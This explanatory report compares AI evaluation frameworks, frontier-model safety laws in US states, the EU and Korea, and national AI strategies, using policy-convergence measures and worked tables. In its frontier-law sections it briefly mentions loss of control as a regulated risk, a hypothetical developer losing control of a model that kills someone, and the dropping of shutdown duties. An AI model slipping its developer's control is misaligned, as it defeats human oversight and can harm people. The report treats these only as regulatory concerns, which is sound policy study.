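# Why AI Evaluation and Readiness Frameworks Look Alike Across Countries, and What the Likeness Shows

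## What are AI evaluation and readiness frameworks, and when do they count as converging?

An AI evaluation framework is a set of rules or guidance on how to test an AI system, judge its capabilities and risks, and act on the findings. A country readiness assessment is a questionnaire or index that rates how prepared a country or its government is to use and govern AI. Governments, regional bodies and international organisations have written many documents of both kinds, most of them since 2017, and the documents resemble one another. The same steps for managing risk recur, developers face similar duties, and countries answer similar questions. When policies grow more alike, political scientists call it policy convergence. They developed ways to measure it in older fields such as environmental law, and most of their distinctions also apply to AI.

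### Rating a system and rating a country

Evaluation frameworks concern AI systems and the people who build or sell them. Some are law, such as the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to set up risk management and data governance, document the system, provide for human oversight and monitor performance after the system goes on the market (summarised in Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*). Others are voluntary, such as the AI Risk Management Framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, which sorts the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. AI companies also write their own. A safety framework is a developer's published document on how it will identify, assess and reduce severe risks from its models, usually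 frontier models, which are the general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time.

Country readiness assessments cover laws, skills, data, computing power and public institutions, but they do not test AI systems. Countries complete UNESCO's questionnaire, the Readiness Assessment Methodology, with UNESCO's help. Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, ranks governments in a yearly index. Governments also publish national AI strategies, which set out what they want from AI and how they plan to get it. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, counted 95 strategies published by the end of 2025, starting with Canada's in 2017.

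Titles don't reliably show which kind of document a framework is. Prabhakar and colleagues call their scheme an evaluation framework, but they designed it to score governments, using only official documents to rate the "implementation readiness" of AI policy in seven countries and the EU. "Readiness" is more ambiguous than "evaluation" because engineers, governments and managers apply it to different things.

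Engineers use "readiness" to mean the maturity of a technology. A technology readiness level (TRL) is a position on a nine-step scale, first developed at NASA, that runs from basic principles observed in research to a system proven in operation. UNESCO and Oxford Insights use the word to mean the preparedness of a country. Management consultants and software vendors mostly mean whether an organisation, such as a company, hospital or ministry, has the data, staff and procedures to use AI. Two readiness frameworks may therefore both have numbered levels but little else in common, and a high rating in one sense can coexist with a low rating in another. For example, a police force can buy a face-recognition product that sits at level nine, yet have no officer able to check its matches and work in a country without a data-protection law.

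### The bodies that write and apply the frameworks

NIST is the measurement and standards agency of the US Department of Commerce. Its unit for testing advanced AI models began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to NIST. By November 2026, the unit's official description was titled NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its third name. The unit signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for national security risks, including those related to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

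Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, also began as an "AI Safety Institute" and took its current name in February 2025. "AI safety institute" remains the convenient general term for a government technical body that tests advanced models, whatever its official name. IAPS's *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* groups the British and American institutes with Japan's because all three began as technical government bodies with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. Singapore has a comparable body, and South Korea opened one in November 2024.

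The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, does some of the same work, but it also helps enforce the AI Act. IAPS describes the American and Japanese work on standards as light-touch, while in the EU such work feeds into a wider regulatory process.

Three international organisations supply much of the text these frameworks share. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly high-income countries, adopted AI principles in 2019. It also runs a policy observatory, in which Faveri and Bhasin count over 1,000 initiatives from more than 70 jurisdictions. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021 and based its readiness questionnaire on it. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, publishes ISO 31000, a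 general standard that describes the risk management process as a cycle of setting scope and identifying, analysing, evaluating and reducing risk. ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, and neither the OECD principles nor the UNESCO recommendation binds governments.

### Being alike and becoming alike

*What Is Policy Convergence and What Causes It?* (Bennett, 1991) uses the economist Clark Kerr's definition of convergence, "the tendency of societies to grow more alike" in their structures, processes and performances. Bennett came to the subject after finding that European countries and the United States had arrived at much the same legal remedies for personal data in automated systems, and that existing accounts of convergence were too loose to explain why. Because convergence in Kerr's sense happens over time, comparing several frameworks at a single point can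 show that they are alike, but not that they have converged.

Knill (2005), in *Introduction*, defines convergence more tightly, as any increase in the similarity of one or more characteristics of a policy across a given set of jurisdictions over a given period. Anyone who reports convergence therefore has to specify the characteristic, the jurisdictions, and the start and end dates. Houlihan, in *Sport policy convergence*, shows why the characteristic matters. Suppose that three countries halve the gap between them in spending per head on youth sport over ten years. At the start, all three paid from the education budget, but now one pays from welfare, another from its sports ministry, and only the third still from education. The countries have converged in how much they spend but diverged in where the money comes from.

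Knill also distinguishes convergence, which is a result, from diffusion, the process in which one jurisdiction's choice changes the chance that another makes the same choice. A government can borrow a policy and rewrite it so thoroughly that the two countries end up no more alike, and countries can come to resemble each other with no contact at all. Another possibility, which matters for young fields, is common ancestry, where several frameworks are similar because their authors drew on the same earlier source. These frameworks can be alike from the day they are published, without later moving towards each other.

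This makes it hard to choose a starting date for AI, because most governments had no framework a decade ago. *Environmental Policy Convergence* (Holzinger, Knill and Sommerer, 2008) faced the same problem with environmental law. It treated two countries that both lacked a policy as dissimilar, because there was nothing to compare. Under that rule, two governments that had no AI frameworks and then write near-identical ones have converged. If measurement starts only once both frameworks exist, the same two governments show no convergence. Either convention is valid, but the first will show a great deal of convergence in any new field of law, because governments are writing rules where they had none.

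### Degree, direction and scope

Holzinger and Knill (2005), in *Causes and conditions of cross-national policy convergence*, split convergence into three measurable parts. Degree is how much the standard deviation of a policy across countries falls between two dates. Direction is whether the mean shifts upward to stricter rules or downward to laxer ones. Scope is the number of countries and policies that a given cause of convergence affects, out of all those under study.

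A hypothetical example shows why degree and direction need separate figures. Five countries require developers to commission outside audits of their AI systems at intervals of one to five years. Some years later, four of the countries have changed the interval.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years between audits, before | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1.41 |
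| Years between audits, after | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0.63 |

At the start, the countries are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2 years from the mean. The squares of those distances add up to 10 and average 2, so the standard deviation is the square root of 2, or 1.41. Afterwards, the distances are 1, 0, 0, 0 and 1, the average square is 0.4, and the standard deviation is 0.63. The spread has fallen by more than half, which is strong convergence. But the mean is still three years, so the group is as strict on average as before. Countries D and E now audit more often, while A and B audit less often, which leaves people in A and B with weaker rules than they had.

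The mean can also move without the spread shrinking. If all five countries lengthen the interval by a year, the mean rises to four years and the standard deviation stays at 1.41, so the rules have become laxer everywhere without converging. Holzinger and Knill speak of convergence "at the top or bottom" only when the spread shrinks and the mean moves.

The direction of convergence has a meaning only where people can agree which end of the scale is the top. Audit intervals are easy to rank, since a shorter one is stricter. Different kinds of rule are harder to rank because a licence requirement is not inherently stricter than a liability law. Holzinger and Knill give the example of media regulation, where limits on harmful content compete with freedom of information and people disagree about which end is the top. Their later book chapter, *Theoretical framework*, allows a partial workaround,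 which is to count the presence of an instrument as the top and its absence as the bottom.

Specifying which countries a claim of convergence covers guards against generalising from a cluster. When the countries in a regional bloc become more alike, differences across the world can increase. Suppose the five countries belong to a sample of twenty, and the other fifteen all audit every three years. If the five agree on a ten-year interval, their own spread drops to zero, but the spread across all twenty rises from 0.71 to about 3.

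The standard deviation is the most common measure of convergence, but Knill lists three others that can give different results for the same figures. Beta-convergence means that laggards catch up with leaders, which happens in the table because the two laxest countries tightened while the two strictest loosened. Gamma-convergence is measured by changes in the ranking, and there is almost none because no country has overtaken another. Delta-convergence means that countries move closer to a model. If the model is a yearly audit, the countries are no closer to it, because their average distance from it was two years before and is two years now. A claim that AI rules are "converging on best practice" is a claim about delta-convergence, and a falling standard deviation does not support it.

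Even with a single measure, a few countries can determine whether policies appear to converge. Holzinger and colleagues tracked how much carbon monoxide limits for passenger cars varied between countries, using the standard deviation divided by the mean. The figure rose from 0.30 in 1980 to 1.03 in 1990, then fell to 0.27 in 2000, which suggests a decade of divergence followed by a decade of convergence. But when they plotted the full distribution, they found that most countries had been converging throughout and a few outliers had caused the jump. Comparisons of AI law often cover fewer than the 24 countries in that study, so a single unusual statute can change the result more.

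### Five layers of agreement

Degree, direction and scope describe how far policies move, but not which parts of them move, and studies of other fields suggest that the parts seldom move together. *Clarifying Convergence* (Pollitt, 2001) divides convergence in public administration reform into four stages: governments talk alike, then make similar decisions, then work in similar ways, then get similar results. Convergence can stop at any stage. Britain adopted a citizen's charter, a public promise of service standards, in 1991, followed by France in 1992 and Belgium and Italy in 1993. The four countries had made similar decisions, but in Italy the charter had so little effect that the government relaunched it in 1995, and in a 1998 survey most Italians could not remember having heard of it.

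Holzinger and colleagues measured a similar gap by comparing 276 pairs of countries on forty environmental policies, scoring each pair from 0 (unlike) to 1 (identical). In 2000 the average was 0.65 for having a policy, 0.61 for using the same kind of instrument and 0.33 for the exact settings, such as limit values or tax rates. Part of the drop comes from the method, because two countries cannot match on a limit value until both have one, and only 21 of the forty policies had such settings. The drop is still large, and it fits Holzinger and Knill's earlier argument that countries sharing a policy are unlikely to choose the same setting because so many values are possible.

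For AI frameworks it is useful to distinguish five layers.

| Layer | Two frameworks agree when | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | they use the same terms, such as "systemic risk" or "human oversight" | what each term covers |
| Structure | they contain the same steps, duties or questions | the point at which a duty begins |
| Thresholds | the same number or condition triggers a duty | how anyone finds out that a system has crossed the line |
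| Measurement methods | evaluators run comparable tests and score them alike | what follows from a bad score |
| Enforcement | authorities have similar powers and use them in similar ways | whether harm actually falls |

A compute threshold, for instance, is the amount of training computation, measured in floating-point operations, above which a rule applies. Two laws may share this structure but set the threshold at different amounts.

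Frameworks can agree at one layer and differ at the next. Two governments could both forbid the release of a model that gives a novice "substantial help" in making a pathogen, and so share the term, the duty and the trigger. But one might have biologists watch volunteers work with the model in a laboratory, while the other scores the model on a multiple-choice exam. The same model could then pass in the first country and fail in the second, and comparing the two legal texts would not reveal why. Faveri and Bhasin report a related split in national AI strategies, which have converged more on broad aims than on the means of pursuing them.

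Disagreement in the upper rows of the table also doesn't rule out agreement in the lower ones. According to NIST, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CAISI in June 2025 to write guidance on how to "measure and improve the security of AI systems". CAISI has since been renamed CAISSI, and its task is the same and worded almost identically, but with "SI systems", for super intelligence, in place of "AI systems". Someone who searched official documents for shared vocabulary would take this one-letter change as a sign that the United States was drifting away from its partners.

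Enforcement is the easiest layer to miss when reading a framework, because a voluntary guide and a statute may describe the same conduct in the same detail. For this reason, Prabhakar and colleagues record legal force separately from content. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 relies on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure, and has no penalties for private firms. In the United States, CAISI secured testing before release through agreements with individual developers, including Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). Under the EU's AI Act, a developer that ignores its duties can be fined.

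## How alike are the rules for the most capable AI models?

Rules for frontier models are few and recent, so one can compare them clause by clause. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper by Laura Caroli and Aalok Mehta for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares nine texts as they stood in June 2026.

Six of the nine are bills from US states. California's S.B. 1047 was the most demanding, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed a less demanding successor, S.B. 53. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's S.B. 315 have also become law, while Michigan's H.B. 4668 and Massachusetts's S. 2630 were still before their legislatures in June. The seventh text is the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document describing how developers can meet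 the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. The eighth is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 20 companies signed in May 2024 around a summit in Seoul. The last is a transparency framework that the AI company Anthropic proposed to legislators.

All nine contain the same four duties:

- The developer writes a safety framework and keeps it up to date.
- It publishes the framework, with commercially sensitive parts removed if necessary.
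- It assesses the risks of its models, including dangerous capabilities.
- It takes measures to reduce the risks it finds.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (S.B. 315) shows how these duties look in a statute. A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it "approaches" ten matters, and then comply with it. These include how it defines the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, applies safeguards, secures unreleased models and reviews the evidence before release. The developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results when it releases a model. But the Act does not name any test or set a result that would make a model too dangerous to release, so two developers could choose very different thresholds and both comply.

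Some people see this openness as a strength. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), another Washington think tank, covers the California, New York and Illinois laws and calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

Several more duties appear in most of the nine texts. All except Anthropic's proposal require developers to protect their models from theft and tampering, especially the weights, the numerical parameters that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. Seven protect whistleblowers. The Seoul commitments do not, and New York removed these protections from the RAISE Act before it was final. Most also require developers to keep records, review the framework about once a year and report incidents. The usual period for keeping records is the life of the model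 plus five years, but in the EU it is ten years.

The nine texts were not written independently, though. Two are successive attempts by the same California senator, and Anthropic wrote its proposal to influence legislation. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes the Illinois act as modelled substantially on the California and New York laws. Agreement between the EU and the American states is therefore more informative than agreement among the states.

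### Where the frameworks differ

The table compares the three state laws with the EU's rules, which combine the binding AI Act and the voluntary Code.

| | California S.B. 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois S.B. 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | over 10²⁶ operations | over 10²⁶ operations | over 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations or more, plus any model the AI Office designates |
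| Developers with full duties | revenue over $500 million a year | revenue over $500 million a year | revenue over $500 million a year | any size |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Risks to assess | weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes without human oversight, loss of control | as in California | as in California | these, plus societal risks such as large-scale manipulation |
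| Scale of harm | over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | as in California | as in California | broader, including rights violations and environmental harm |
| Outside checks | developer describes any it uses | developer describes any it uses | yearly compliance audit from 2028 | outside evaluation of the model, with two exemptions |
| Whistleblower protection | yes | no | yes | yes |
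| Duty to be able to shut a model down | no | no | no | no |

The American threshold for training compute is 10²⁶ operations, ten times the 10²⁵ threshold for the EU's strictest tier. CSIS reports that in May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that estimates training compute, listed three models above 10²⁶ operations and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. By that count, the EU's strictest tier covered about six times as many models as the American threshold. The EU also has a lower tier, starting at 10²³ operations, where a developer only has to supply technical documentation and a copyright policy.

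The three models above the American threshold were Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. Anthropic's Mythos was not among them, even though its reported ability to find thousands of software vulnerabilities had led the White House to consider government review before release. Either Mythos used less compute or Epoch had no estimate for it. Either way, the list does not reliably show which models worry governments most.

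Legislators have tried other ways of defining which models to cover. Michigan's bill uses spending instead of compute. It covers developers that spent more than $5 million on a model and more than $100 million on all their models over the previous year. CSIS thinks the aim was to catch cheap but capable models such as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that reportedly cost $6 million. The EU AI Office can bring a smaller model under the rules by designating it. An early draft of S.B. 53 included a slower process, in which California's attorney general could propose adding smaller developers but the legislature would have to agree.

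The EU's deadlines for reporting incidents are stricter than those of US states in some cases and looser in others. A developer in the EU has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days to report a death, while New York usually allows three days for either. California usually allows 15 days for any incident. The Illinois bill allows 72 hours, according to its text and Latham & Watkins, although CSIS lists the limit as 15 days. Michigan's bill lets developers decide whether and how to report.

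Reporting requirements also differ, but Illinois is closer to the EU than a comparison of casualty figures suggests. CSIS compares the American definition of a catastrophe, which has a threshold of 50 people, with the EU's definition of a "serious incident", which a single death can meet. But the American threshold defines the risks that a developer must plan for. Illinois requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", which includes any loss of control of a model that kills or injures someone.

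The two differ more on theft. Under the Illinois rules, a developer must report stolen model weights as theft only if the theft leads to death or injury. The EU's Code lists a serious cybersecurity breach as an incident in its own right, with a five-day reporting deadline.

The first version of New York's RAISE bill required third-party evaluation, but legislators removed the requirement after fierce opposition. California added a similar duty to S.B. 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. In Europe, the AI Act allows developers to evaluate their own models, but the Code calls for outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the developer cannot find qualified experts. Companies objected that this exceeded the Act. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chaired the Code's working group on technical risk mitigation, argued that companies should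 not "grade their own homework".

The Illinois audit and the EU's outside evaluation check different things, although CSIS treats them as versions of one measure. The Illinois auditor reports on the developer's internal controls and on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. The auditor may see unredacted documents but has no duty to test the model. An outside evaluator under the Code examines the model itself. A developer that carefully applies lenient thresholds could therefore pass the Illinois audit and still get an unfavorable result from an evaluator in Europe.

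Shutdown powers have almost disappeared. S.B. 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut down a model and its copies was one of the bill's most controversial provisions. None of the later state bills includes such a requirement, and EU legislators never considered one when they negotiated the AI Act. An early version of RAISE would have forbidden the release of models that posed too high a risk, but New York dropped that provision too. The Seoul commitments, which are voluntary, do include a promise to withhold such models, so on this point they are stricter than the state laws.

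Anthropic acted in line with that promise in April 2026 by giving Mythos only to a limited group of vetted organisations. CSIS points out that no authority could have forced this decision, and that another company might have released the model.

### Agreement on how, disagreement on what

CSIS finds that the frameworks converge on the procedure for governing a model: writing a framework, publishing it, assessing the risks, and reducing them. They diverge on which companies and models the rules cover, which risks developers must consider, and how much harm counts as a catastrophe.

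The distinction is useful because the same procedure takes more work when its scope is wider. A developer that sells a model in both California and the EU must assess risks in both, but for California it has to assess only weapons, unsupervised crime and cyberattacks, and loss of control. For the EU, it must also assess whether the model could manipulate large numbers of people or threaten fundamental rights, which requires other tests and experts.

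However, the line between "how" and "what" is less clear than the summary implies. Deadlines, audits and whistleblower protection are all part of how a government oversees a model, and CSIS's own findings show disagreement about each. It would be more exact to say that the frameworks agree on what developers should do by themselves, but disagree about which developers have to do it and how closely anyone else checks.

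There is also some evidence that the rules have converged over time, most clearly in RAISE. Early versions covered models that cost at least $100 million in compute, with a separate tier for distilled models, which learn from the outputs of larger ones. The final version replaced both with the threshold and revenue test in S.B. 53. Massachusetts adopted the same test. CSIS suggests that S.B. 53 had a "lock-in effect": once California had passed a version that industry could accept, other states moved towards it.

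Most of these changes made the rules laxer. New York dropped outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and the ban on releasing high-risk models. One change brought more risks within the law by lowering the threshold for a catastrophe from 100 deaths in earlier bills to 50 in S.B. 53 and its successors. In July 2026, Illinois departed from the California model by making audits compulsory. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as an emerging patchwork, even though the three laws share most of their text.

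All of this before-and-after evidence is American. For the EU and the states, CSIS shows that the final texts are alike and that many of the same people and companies helped to shape them, but it doesn't compare successive drafts to see whether the two sides grew closer. Their compute thresholds show no sign of converging, since the states have settled on 10²⁶ operations and the EU has stayed at 10²⁵.

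### Korea, Japan and Singapore

The nine texts come from the United States, the EU and the companies. Even the Seoul commitments are promises by companies, not Korean law. If the four shared duties are a global baseline, as CSIS proposes, they should also appear in rules written by Asian governments.

South Korea's rules come closest to the American and European ones. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, and Article 32 sets safety duties for the most capable systems. According to 김 (2026), in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*, an article in the Korean edition of ZDNet, operators must identify, assess and reduce risks during development and operation, set up a risk management system to monitor and respond to incidents, and submit the results to the minister of science and ICT. The assessment and mitigation duties directly match the American and European ones, and the risk management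 system serves many of the same purposes as a safety framework.

The exception is publication. Under Article 32, the results go to the ministry, whereas California and the EU's Code call for developers to publish at least part of their frameworks. Publication lets researchers, journalists and rival companies check a developer's promises. If the report goes only to a ministry, officials have to do the checking.

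Korea uses the same compute figure as the American states, 10²⁶ operations, but reaching it in cumulative training compute is only one of three conditions a system must meet to fall under Article 32. The system must also use the most advanced AI technology and risk a broad and serious effect on life, physical safety or fundamental rights. A model could therefore exceed 10²⁶ operations without being subject to the Korean duties, a difference from California that a comparison of compute thresholds alone would miss. The Korean test and the EU's list of risks include fundamental rights, but California's list does not.

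The Korean law is also closer in scope to the EU's AI Act than to California's S.B. 53. Besides the frontier duties, it has rules for "high-impact" AI in areas such as healthcare, energy and transport, and it requires labels on AI-generated content, as 윤 (2026) explains in *불 붙는 美 'AI 개발 감속론'…韓 'AI기본법' 다시 보니*. The AI Act likewise covers both high-risk uses and general-purpose models, while S.B. 53 covers only frontier models.

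Korean officials presented the frontier duties as a world first, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, though similar EU duties had applied since August 2025. In the same briefing, a deputy minister said that the government was starting from "the most basic level of global consensus". This amounts to saying that Korea followed others, which fits the text of the rules better than the claim to be first.

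Japan chose a different kind of law. According to Prabhakar and colleagues, its AI Promotion Act, in full force since September 2025, imposes no penalties and authorises national planning and support for research. Ministries turn general principles into guidance for their own sectors.

Singapore has no comparable statute and relies on official guidance and sector-specific laws. Its Model AI Governance Framework recommends practices for internal governance, human involvement, operations and communication. AI Verify lets companies test their systems and report the results. Singapore added a framework for generative AI in 2024 and another in January 2026 for agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out several steps through other software before a person reviews the outcome. Prabhakar and colleagues note that policies elsewhere often don't address agents directly, so Singapore's voluntary guidance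 on agents is more specific than many laws.

Prabhakar and colleagues give a small example of how much legal force can vary. They rate policies from 1, where a search finds no relevant provision, to 5, where the provision is fully specified. On legal status alone, the EU's AI Act and Korea's AI Basic Act would each get 5, and Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework would get 2. They stress that these scores don't measure quality, since Singapore's guidance can describe a practice more clearly than a broadly worded statute does.

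Britain asks existing regulators to apply five general principles, and India published voluntary guidelines in November 2025 that propose an incident database and an AI safety institute. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute. China has binding rules, spread across separate instruments on content, platforms, data and cybersecurity.

Two laws with the top score for legal status can still differ in how much pressure they put on developers. The EU's Act is binding, but it states its main frontier duties in general terms, and most of the detail is in a Code that developers may decline to sign. Korea's duties are binding, and the minister has fact-finding powers, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. But the government has put guidance before penalties in the first year, as 심 (2026) reports in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*, an article on the views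 of Amazon's cloud business.

The four duties also appear in Asia, but only Korea has made most of them binding, and it does not require publication. Japan and Singapore use some of the same terms and give much of the same advice, but do not make it mandatory.

### One model under three laws

These differences would affect, for example, an American developer with annual revenue of $2 billion that trains a general-purpose model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and offers it to users in California, the EU and Korea.

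| | California | EU | Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the model covered? | yes, on compute; the company's revenue brings the full duties | yes, on compute | only if it also meets the conditions on advanced technology and serious impact |
| Written plan | publish a safety framework and follow it | adopt a safety framework if it signs the Code, or show compliance another way | set up a risk management system |
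| Risk work | assess and reduce catastrophic risks | evaluate the model; assess and reduce a wider set of risks | identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the life cycle |
| Disclosure at release | transparency report | technical documentation and copyright policy | none specific to Article 32 |
| Reports to government | serious incidents within 15 days | serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | results of its safety measures |
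| Outside evaluation | optional | expected under the Code, with exemptions | none specific to Article 32 |

The company can run one set of tests for weapons and cyberattack risks and use the results in all three places. But it needs additional tests for the societal risks in the EU's rules and a separate submission for the Korean ministry. It may also need a representative in Korea, because the law applies to foreign systems that affect Korean users or markets (Cooley, *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, 2026).

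If the company in the example trains the model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations instead, it has no frontier duties in California or Korea, but its duties in the EU stay the same. A more efficient training method could produce this result without making the model any less capable.

If compute stays at 2 × 10²⁶ but revenue is only $100 million, the company's position in the EU and Korea does not change. In California, it would still have to publish a basic transparency report and report serious incidents. Because the company is smaller, it would not need a safety framework, the first of the four shared duties, even though the model and its risks are the same.

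Now suppose that the original company loses control of the model and someone dies, but no one else's life is in danger. The company has ten days to report the death in the EU and 15 in California. In Korea, it must already have a system for responding to such incidents, and it must include its handling of the case in what it submits to the ministry. If it also operated in New York after the RAISE Act took effect, its first deadline would be 72 hours.

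### What is in force at the end of 2026

Several of the rules in these comparisons do not apply yet. The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Regulation 2026/1744 later revised the timetable for several of the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems, which are a separate part of the Act. California's S.B. 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins, but CSIS gives a date a year later.

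New York's law starts on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed the negotiated amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a briefing by the law firm Wiley. The state had begun registering companies by mid-November. In Illinois, large developers must file a disclosure statement from January 2027, but they do not have to publish a framework or hire an auditor until January 2028. For now, state law does not require any American developer to undergo an outside audit of its frontier safety work.

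Maximum penalties differ too. In New York and Illinois, the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while California's limit is $1 million. These are small sums for the companies involved, since the main duties apply only to those that earn more than $500 million a year.

Korea has already amended its law. The changes that took effect on 21 July 2026 concern public purchasing of AI and help for people who have difficulty using it, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026). The three conditions for frontier duties were unchanged in November.

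The American rules are the least settled, because Congress could override the state laws. A bipartisan draft from June 2026 would suspend them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). CSIS finds the same core duties in the draft's section on frontier models, so the structure of the state laws could survive even if the laws did not. A Senate draft from September would also override state AI laws, but it would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The states had abandoned comparable powers as too controversial.

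Illinois prepared for a federal law by allowing developers to comply with an equivalent federal standard instead of the state's. The federal standard must include incident reporting and independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois. The June 2026 executive order that set up voluntary government access to models before release requires neither.

Australia may be the next country to join the group. 김 reports that in November 2026 its government announced plans for a law that would provide for independent evaluation, mandatory incident reporting and a dedicated regulator. The government has not decided which models the law will cover or when it will take effect.

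## How alike are national AI strategies and readiness assessments?

Only a few governments have written rules for frontier models, but 95 have published a national AI strategy, and another 30 were drafting one at the end of 2025. Strategies are less binding than statutes, because a government that misses a strategy's aims rarely faces a legal penalty. As one would expect, governments agree more easily in strategies than in law, but mostly on a few broad promises.

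### What the strategies have in common

Faveri and Bhasin looked for national AI strategies in 205 UN member and non-member states. They counted only documents that deal solely with AI and cover the whole country, which ruled out general digital strategies and single-sector plans. After excluding strategies they could not obtain and those not in English, they had 74 documents. An updated strategy counts as a separate document, so a country can appear more than once.

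They read the documents once to draw up a list of themes and again to record which themes each document contains. The themes cover goals (what the government wants to achieve), approaches (how it plans to do so) and principles (the values it promises to uphold). A strategy scores 1 for each theme it contains and 0 for each one it doesn't. Spain's 2024 strategy, for example, scores 1 for supporting research because it mentions new university courses in AI and training grants.

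| Theme | Kind | Strategies with the theme, out of 74 |
|---|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | approach | 71 |
| Ethical use of AI | principle | 68 |
| Building national capacity | goal | 61 |
| Becoming a leader in AI | goal | 59 |
| Human dignity; diversity and inclusion | principles | fewer than 35 each |
| Public consultation; legislation and regulation | approaches | fewer than 30 each |
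| Human rights | goal | 23 |
| National security | goal | 15 |

Almost every government promises ethical AI, but fewer than a third make human rights a goal. Faveri and Bhasin see a risk of "ethics washing", where governments adopt ethical language without commitments to back it up. That reading is plausible, but other policies may cover what an AI strategy leaves out. A country may protect rights through its constitution or its data-protection law, and Faveri and Bhasin point out that national security often has its own strategy.

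They also describe the themes with low counts as areas of divergence, which is only partly right. For example, 59 of the 74 strategies are alike in not making national security a goal. Of the 2,701 possible pairs of strategies, neither has the goal in 1,711 and both have it in 105, so 67% of pairs match. In their work on environmental policy, Holzinger and colleagues counted two countries without a policy as dissimilar. Under that rule, only 4% of pairs match. For research support, both methods give 92%. If shared omissions count as agreement, strategies differ most on themes that about half of them contain, which may include human dignity and diversity.

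### Three regional strategies

Faveri and Bhasin also coded the strategies of the African Union (AU), the EU and the Nordic-Baltic region, and compared each with the national strategies of its members.

The match was closest in Africa. Only two goals in the national strategies were missing from the African Union (AU) strategy, and both the national and AU strategies emphasised growth, benefits to society, ethical use and data protection. Faveri and Bhasin suggest that governments with little capacity to make AI policy used the AU text as a template. Kenya's 2025 strategy supports this by describing the AU's as a "robust framework", according to Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026), who compile the Oxford Insights index. But the AU endorsed its strategy only in 2024, so African governments with older strategies cannot have copied the final text. Any likeness in those older strategies must have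 another origin.

In the EU, the European Commission and the member states agreed on economic leadership, skills and regulation. They differed on social aims, with the Commission putting more weight on diversity and inclusion and member states mentioning human rights and national security more often as goals. Timing is a problem here too, because the current EU strategy dates from 2025, although it grew out of a 2018 plan.

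The Nordic-Baltic strategy shares five goals and ten approaches with the national strategies. Governments in the region agree on ethics and democracy, but their national plans for talent, research and business go well beyond the regional text. Faveri and Bhasin describe that text as closer to a declaration of values than a working plan.

The method may exaggerate the AU's lead over the Nordic-Baltic region, because a regional document that covers more topics has more chances to match a national one. A brief declaration will match few themes even if the governments behind it agree completely.

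### Have the strategies become more alike?

Faveri and Bhasin conclude that convergence sped up after 2020. Their data are better evidence that strategies are alike than that they have become more alike, partly because the number of strategies varies so much from year to year.

| Year | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategies in the study | 3 | 5 | 18 | 9 | 11 | 5 | 6 | 12 | 5 |

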